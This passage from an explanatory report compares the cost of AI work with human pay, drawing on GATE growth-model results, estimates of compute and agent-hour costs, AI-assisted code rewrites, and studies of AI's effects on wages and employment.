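This conclusion depends on training requirements being far larger than runtime requirements. With Davidson's lower figure of 10³¹ FLOP and the same runtime requirement, the compute that trained the system would run only about 32 million digital workers for a year. That is less than 1% of the world's workforce, so a long time could pass between developing the first AI able to do everything and having enough compute to replace people with it. Davidson notes that if the training requirement were below 10²⁸ FLOP, there might be too few AI workers to speed up research much.

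### Growth and investment

Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Even with conservative assumptions, the economy has enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

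*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50% to 70%. This follows from the production function. If digital workers are plentiful on the tasks they can do, going from 10% to 30% automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output by about half even with no new buildings or machines. If that increase takes two years, output grows by more than 20% a year.

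The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion. World labor income is around $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of it, so the planner will pay a great deal to automate sooner. Potlogea and Ho do not know why real investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or taxes, or doubt that full automation will happen, and concede that the model could be wrong in ways investors can see. They also call the model's 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

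The GATE paper tries to moderate its results by making research less rewarding, making investors unsure how much AI can automate, and preventing displaced workers from changing tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation. With the first two changes, initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The similar results across versions of the model are weak evidence because every version starts with investment far above actual spending. The growth results are better read as showing what follows if compute can substitute for nearly all labor.

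### The missing wage

GATE has no labor market, so it does not report wages. But Golub notes that, apart from the side effects of research, a planner's choices match those of a competitive economy with complete markets. So the model still implies a wage, equal to what one more worker would add to output.

That wage rises early on. Digital workers are so plentiful on the automated tasks that work on those tasks earns almost nothing, and nearly all labor income goes to people. In the example above, where automation goes from 10% to 30%, pay rises by about half along with output.

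Once AI can do everything, the wage ceiling applies to every task. As in Restrepo's model, people would specialize in the task where they save the most compute, here the hardest one, and earn what it costs to run a digital worker on it. At the initial prices that is $350,000 a year, far more than people earn now. If the cost of effective compute fell by a factor of 1,000, the wage would be $350 a year. GATE allows for much larger improvements, up to 100,000-fold in hardware and 10,000-fold in algorithms.

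The $350 figure is too low because it keeps interest at 5%. Each worker in GATE, human or digital, also uses ordinary capital such as buildings. As digital workers become cheaper, ordinary capital becomes relatively scarce and earns a higher return. If money can move freely between ordinary capital and chips, investors will demand the same return from both. A thousandfold fall in the cost of effective compute then lowers the wage by a factor of about 11, so the ceiling might not fall below today's pay.

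Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation. For example, training in the model stops once there are no human tasks left to learn, although an AI might still learn to do valuable things that no person can. The eventual wage is therefore among GATE's least reliable predictions.

### Other weaknesses

Golub recommended publishing the paper and praised its treatment of hardware and software, but doubted that one fixed number could describe how human and AI work complement each other. An AI that handles routine tasks makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a better AI might replace or supervise her. He thought allowing for this could change many of the model's qualitative predictions. He also disliked the idea of accumulating digital workers, since people actually accumulate algorithms and chips.

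*GATE* lists many of its own limits. Some make its predictions too conservative, such as leaving out technological progress outside AI. Others probably make automation too fast. The model ignores the supply of training data and does not separately treat physical work, which needs robots as well as computation. It includes no new tasks for people and no laws reserving jobs for them. It also assumes that displaced workers either switch tasks instantly or never work again.

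The most direct challenge to the timing is that training runs may not be able to grow large enough. *GATE* cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph showing that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Even after the maximum 10,000-fold improvement in algorithms, the full training requirement is about 3 × 10³² physical FLOP, which is above that range. Using the longest possible thinking time reduces it to 10³⁰, which is within the range, but then each digital worker on the hardest task needs 100,000 times as much runtime compute. If training were limited in this way, the cost of running AI would determine when firms automate the hardest tasks.

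## What AI work costs compared with human pay

Each model depends on assumptions about how much compute a job takes and what that compute costs. By late 2026 there was enough data to check some of these assumptions, but the figures measure four things: how many AI workers the world's chips could run, what the chips cost, what a fixed level of AI performance costs, and what a finished piece of work costs. Only the cost of finished work can be compared directly with a wage, and the least data is available on it.

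### How many agents the chips could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents could run on the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code. Because chip production depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI converted projected memory shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

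Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number of agents using the most capable models at 33 to 171 million. Because they would work nights and weekends, their hours would match those of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 58 times as many. The number also depends on how fast each agent must run. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that runs many realistic coding sessions on one system and measures the trade-off between total output and each agent's speed.

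Many of these agents would fail at work a person can do, so they are not digital workers in the models' sense. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks AI could already do, and Epoch AI warned that it did not mean AI could do 7 million people's jobs.

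Li and Bye estimate that AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if they sold 20% of this compute at current API prices, the prices developers pay to use their models. Dividing that revenue by the hours a fifth of the agents would work gives roughly $45 per agent-hour at the low end of both ranges and $18 at the high end. Pairing the low end of one range with the high end of the other gives $9 or $92. At $18 to $45 an hour, 2,000 hours of agent work, a human working year, would cost $36,000 to $90,000, a range that includes many American salaries. If the chips ran the DeepSeek model and earned the same revenue, an agent-hour would cost roughly $0.80 to $1.60.

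Those prices may not last. If the leading developers kept growing at their recent rate, their revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. To bring in that much from the same amount of agent time, they would have to charge between $3 and $17 an hour.

### What the chips cost

AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The chip newsletter *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI count of about 20 million AI chips in data centers in mid-2026.

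The growth models count FLOP, which misses part of the increase in capacity for running AI. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity index also includes the effects of memory and communication between chips. The same number of FLOP therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so a runtime requirement stated in FLOP can go out of date even if the software stays the same.

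Chips are also delivering more performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years amounts to a doubling about every 21 months, compared with every 30 months in GATE's default settings.

GATE's starting price for hardware also looks high. Google's TPU v6e chip provides 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. With eight bits per calculation, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year per dollar, 14 times GATE's default. However, chips don't run at full capacity all year, and most spending goes to Nvidia's chips, which have higher profit margins.

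A firm deciding whether to automate cares more about the rent on a chip than its purchase price. Rent has to cover wear, electricity and the building as well as the owner's profit, and it can rise when chips are scarce even if each new generation is better value. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, compute could stay expensive despite the new chips, and the wage ceiling would fall more slowly than hardware prices suggest.

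### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

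Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks that include software engineering, while an older analysis by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the price falls more slowly as a performance level ages. Roodman and Bye find that it falls by 66% a quarter when the level is new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later.

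Even the lowest of these rates is faster than GATE's starting rate of roughly 2.2-fold a year. GATE's digital worker for the hardest task would become affordable in about 13 months at Roodman and Bye's rate, or 21 months at 5-fold a year, instead of nearly four years.

The measured price differs somewhat from GATE's cost, though. *The Price of Progress* attributes the price decline to economic forces as well as to better hardware and algorithms, and competition can eliminate a profit margin only once. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's post, adds that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices.

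New abilities can still be expensive. *The Price of Progress* points out that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from using costlier models. But Epoch AI argues that high inference costs may be short-lived because a given capability gets cheaper so quickly. In the growth models, running costs could therefore delay automation by a year or two after AI first manages a task, and then matter much less.

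### The cost of finished work

A benchmark price leaves out failed attempts at a job and the time people spend checking the result. Suppose a firm lets an AI try a job first and gives it to a person if the AI fails. This saves money when

cost of the AI run + cost of checking < chance of success × cost of the person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human costs on the same tasks, most of them in software. More than 80% of the successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of an expert's pay for the same work. At that cost, an AI could attempt a task several times and still be cheaper than the expert. But the comparison excludes the cost of failed runs and of checking the work, and the best models at the time succeeded only about half the time on tasks that took people an hour.

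Larger projects show why an hourly rate can be misleading.

| Project | AI bill | Elapsed time | Bill per elapsed hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot rewrite | $120,000 | 14.5 weeks | $49 |
| Bun rewrite | $165,000 | 11 days | $625 |
| Attack on HAWK | $100,000 | 60 hours | $1,700 |

In the first project, coding agents translated the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent into the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project used about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of work by Stephen Toub, the engineer who led it. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

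Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) explains that the full cost includes more than the token bill, because teammates also built connecting software and reviewed the work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes automated testing and human review across 128 batches of changes.

Still, the saving is probably real. If the alternative was five engineers at $200,000 a year each for one to two years, the rewrite would have cost $1 million to $2 million. The AI version cost about $132,000, including three weeks of Toub's time. To wipe out even the smaller saving, about 16 teammates would have had to work full time on the AI version for all 14.5 weeks.

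But GitHub might never have hired that team. The summary of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as writing that the rest of the team kept expanding the software during the rewrite. AI made a new project worthwhile here, and there is no sign that it replaced anyone already doing the work.

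Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, went through a similar rewrite. Dozens of agents working in parallel translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, and Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, gives an estimated cost of $165,000 for the model usage. That is 13 times the cost of GitHub's project per elapsed hour, a measure that depends on how many agents work at once, but only about twice the cost per line, at 31 cents against 15. The per-line comparison is rough because the Bun figure counts lines translated and the GitHub figure counts lines produced.

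Both projects were unusually well suited to AI because the old program served as a specification for the new one. Bun also had a large set of tests that could check the new code automatically. Engineer's Codex notes that software built from scratch is harder to verify, and that agents tend to miss hidden behavior in an old system.

The HAWK result looks the most expensive by the hour. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Few cryptographers earn the $1,700 an hour that the AI work cost. But at $150 an hour, the same $100,000 would pay for only about four months of one cryptographer's time, and two years of expert review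 had not found the attack.

The $100,000 figure is not a reliable estimate of the normal price of a cryptographic discovery, because a fair average would include attempts that found nothing. It is also hard to compare with a wage, because a wage ceiling requires a human job with known pay, and no person had done the same work as the HAWK attack.

### When AI could do the work but wasn't worth using

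In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li, Fleming and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of building and running computer vision systems for tasks that people do by eye but AI could do, and compared it with the wages a firm would save. Only 23% of the wages paid for these tasks went to work that would cost firms less to automate.

One example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye, so a camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. The obstacle is mostly the fixed cost of a custom system for a small amount of work, so cheaper runtime compute would hardly help.

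The study also concluded that automation would spread faster if a provider sold the same system to many firms. Developers of general-purpose models now do something similar, since they pay for training once and thousands of businesses use the result. A bakery would still have to buy cameras and fit the system into its routine. The 2024 finding therefore still matters for physical workplaces, but it is a poor guide to tasks that an existing model can do from a typed request.

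### Whether capability or cost is the limit

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human reviewers judged whether a client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

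The average project took a professional about 29 hours and cost about $630, or roughly $22 an hour. Under the rule for finished work, an AI with a 2.5% chance of success on such a project is worth trying first only if the run and the checking together cost less than $16. With a 41.3% chance, the limit is $260, which would pay for about 6 to 14 hours of agent time at $18 to $45 an hour if checking were free.

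In 2025, capability was the main limit on using AI for this kind of work. Even if the AI had been free, the savings would barely have covered the cost of the time spent opening and inspecting its files. By late 2026 the economics look much better, but a firm that hands over randomly chosen projects will still have to redo more than half of them. Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its general capabilities index.

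Cost still matters for work that AI can already do. Sevilla's finding that demand is outrunning supply suggests customers would use more AI if compute were more plentiful or cheaper. The evidence therefore fits a mixture of Restrepo's two transitions, in which AI's capabilities determine which jobs firms can hand over and the supply of compute limits how much of that work AI does.

### Pay in exposed jobs

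In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed US adults, published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. The survey measures who does the work, but pay may not change in the same way.

Studies of the first few years after ChatGPT's release found mixed effects on pay and employment. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that the monthly earnings of freelancers in the most affected occupations on one online platform fell by about 5%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed occupations relative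 to others, while pay changed little.

None of these studies shows wages following the price of AI. The freelancers could have earned less because they got fewer jobs, with no change in their rates. The American result is consistent with employers cutting hiring before pay, but it could also reflect other changes in the market for young workers. All three studies predate the models that can finish 41% of freelance projects.

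One could test the wage ceiling directly by tracking what people earn for one narrow task, such as translating a page, as the full cost of equally good AI work falls below it. If the ceiling applies, human pay should start to fall with the AI cost at about the point where the two are equal.
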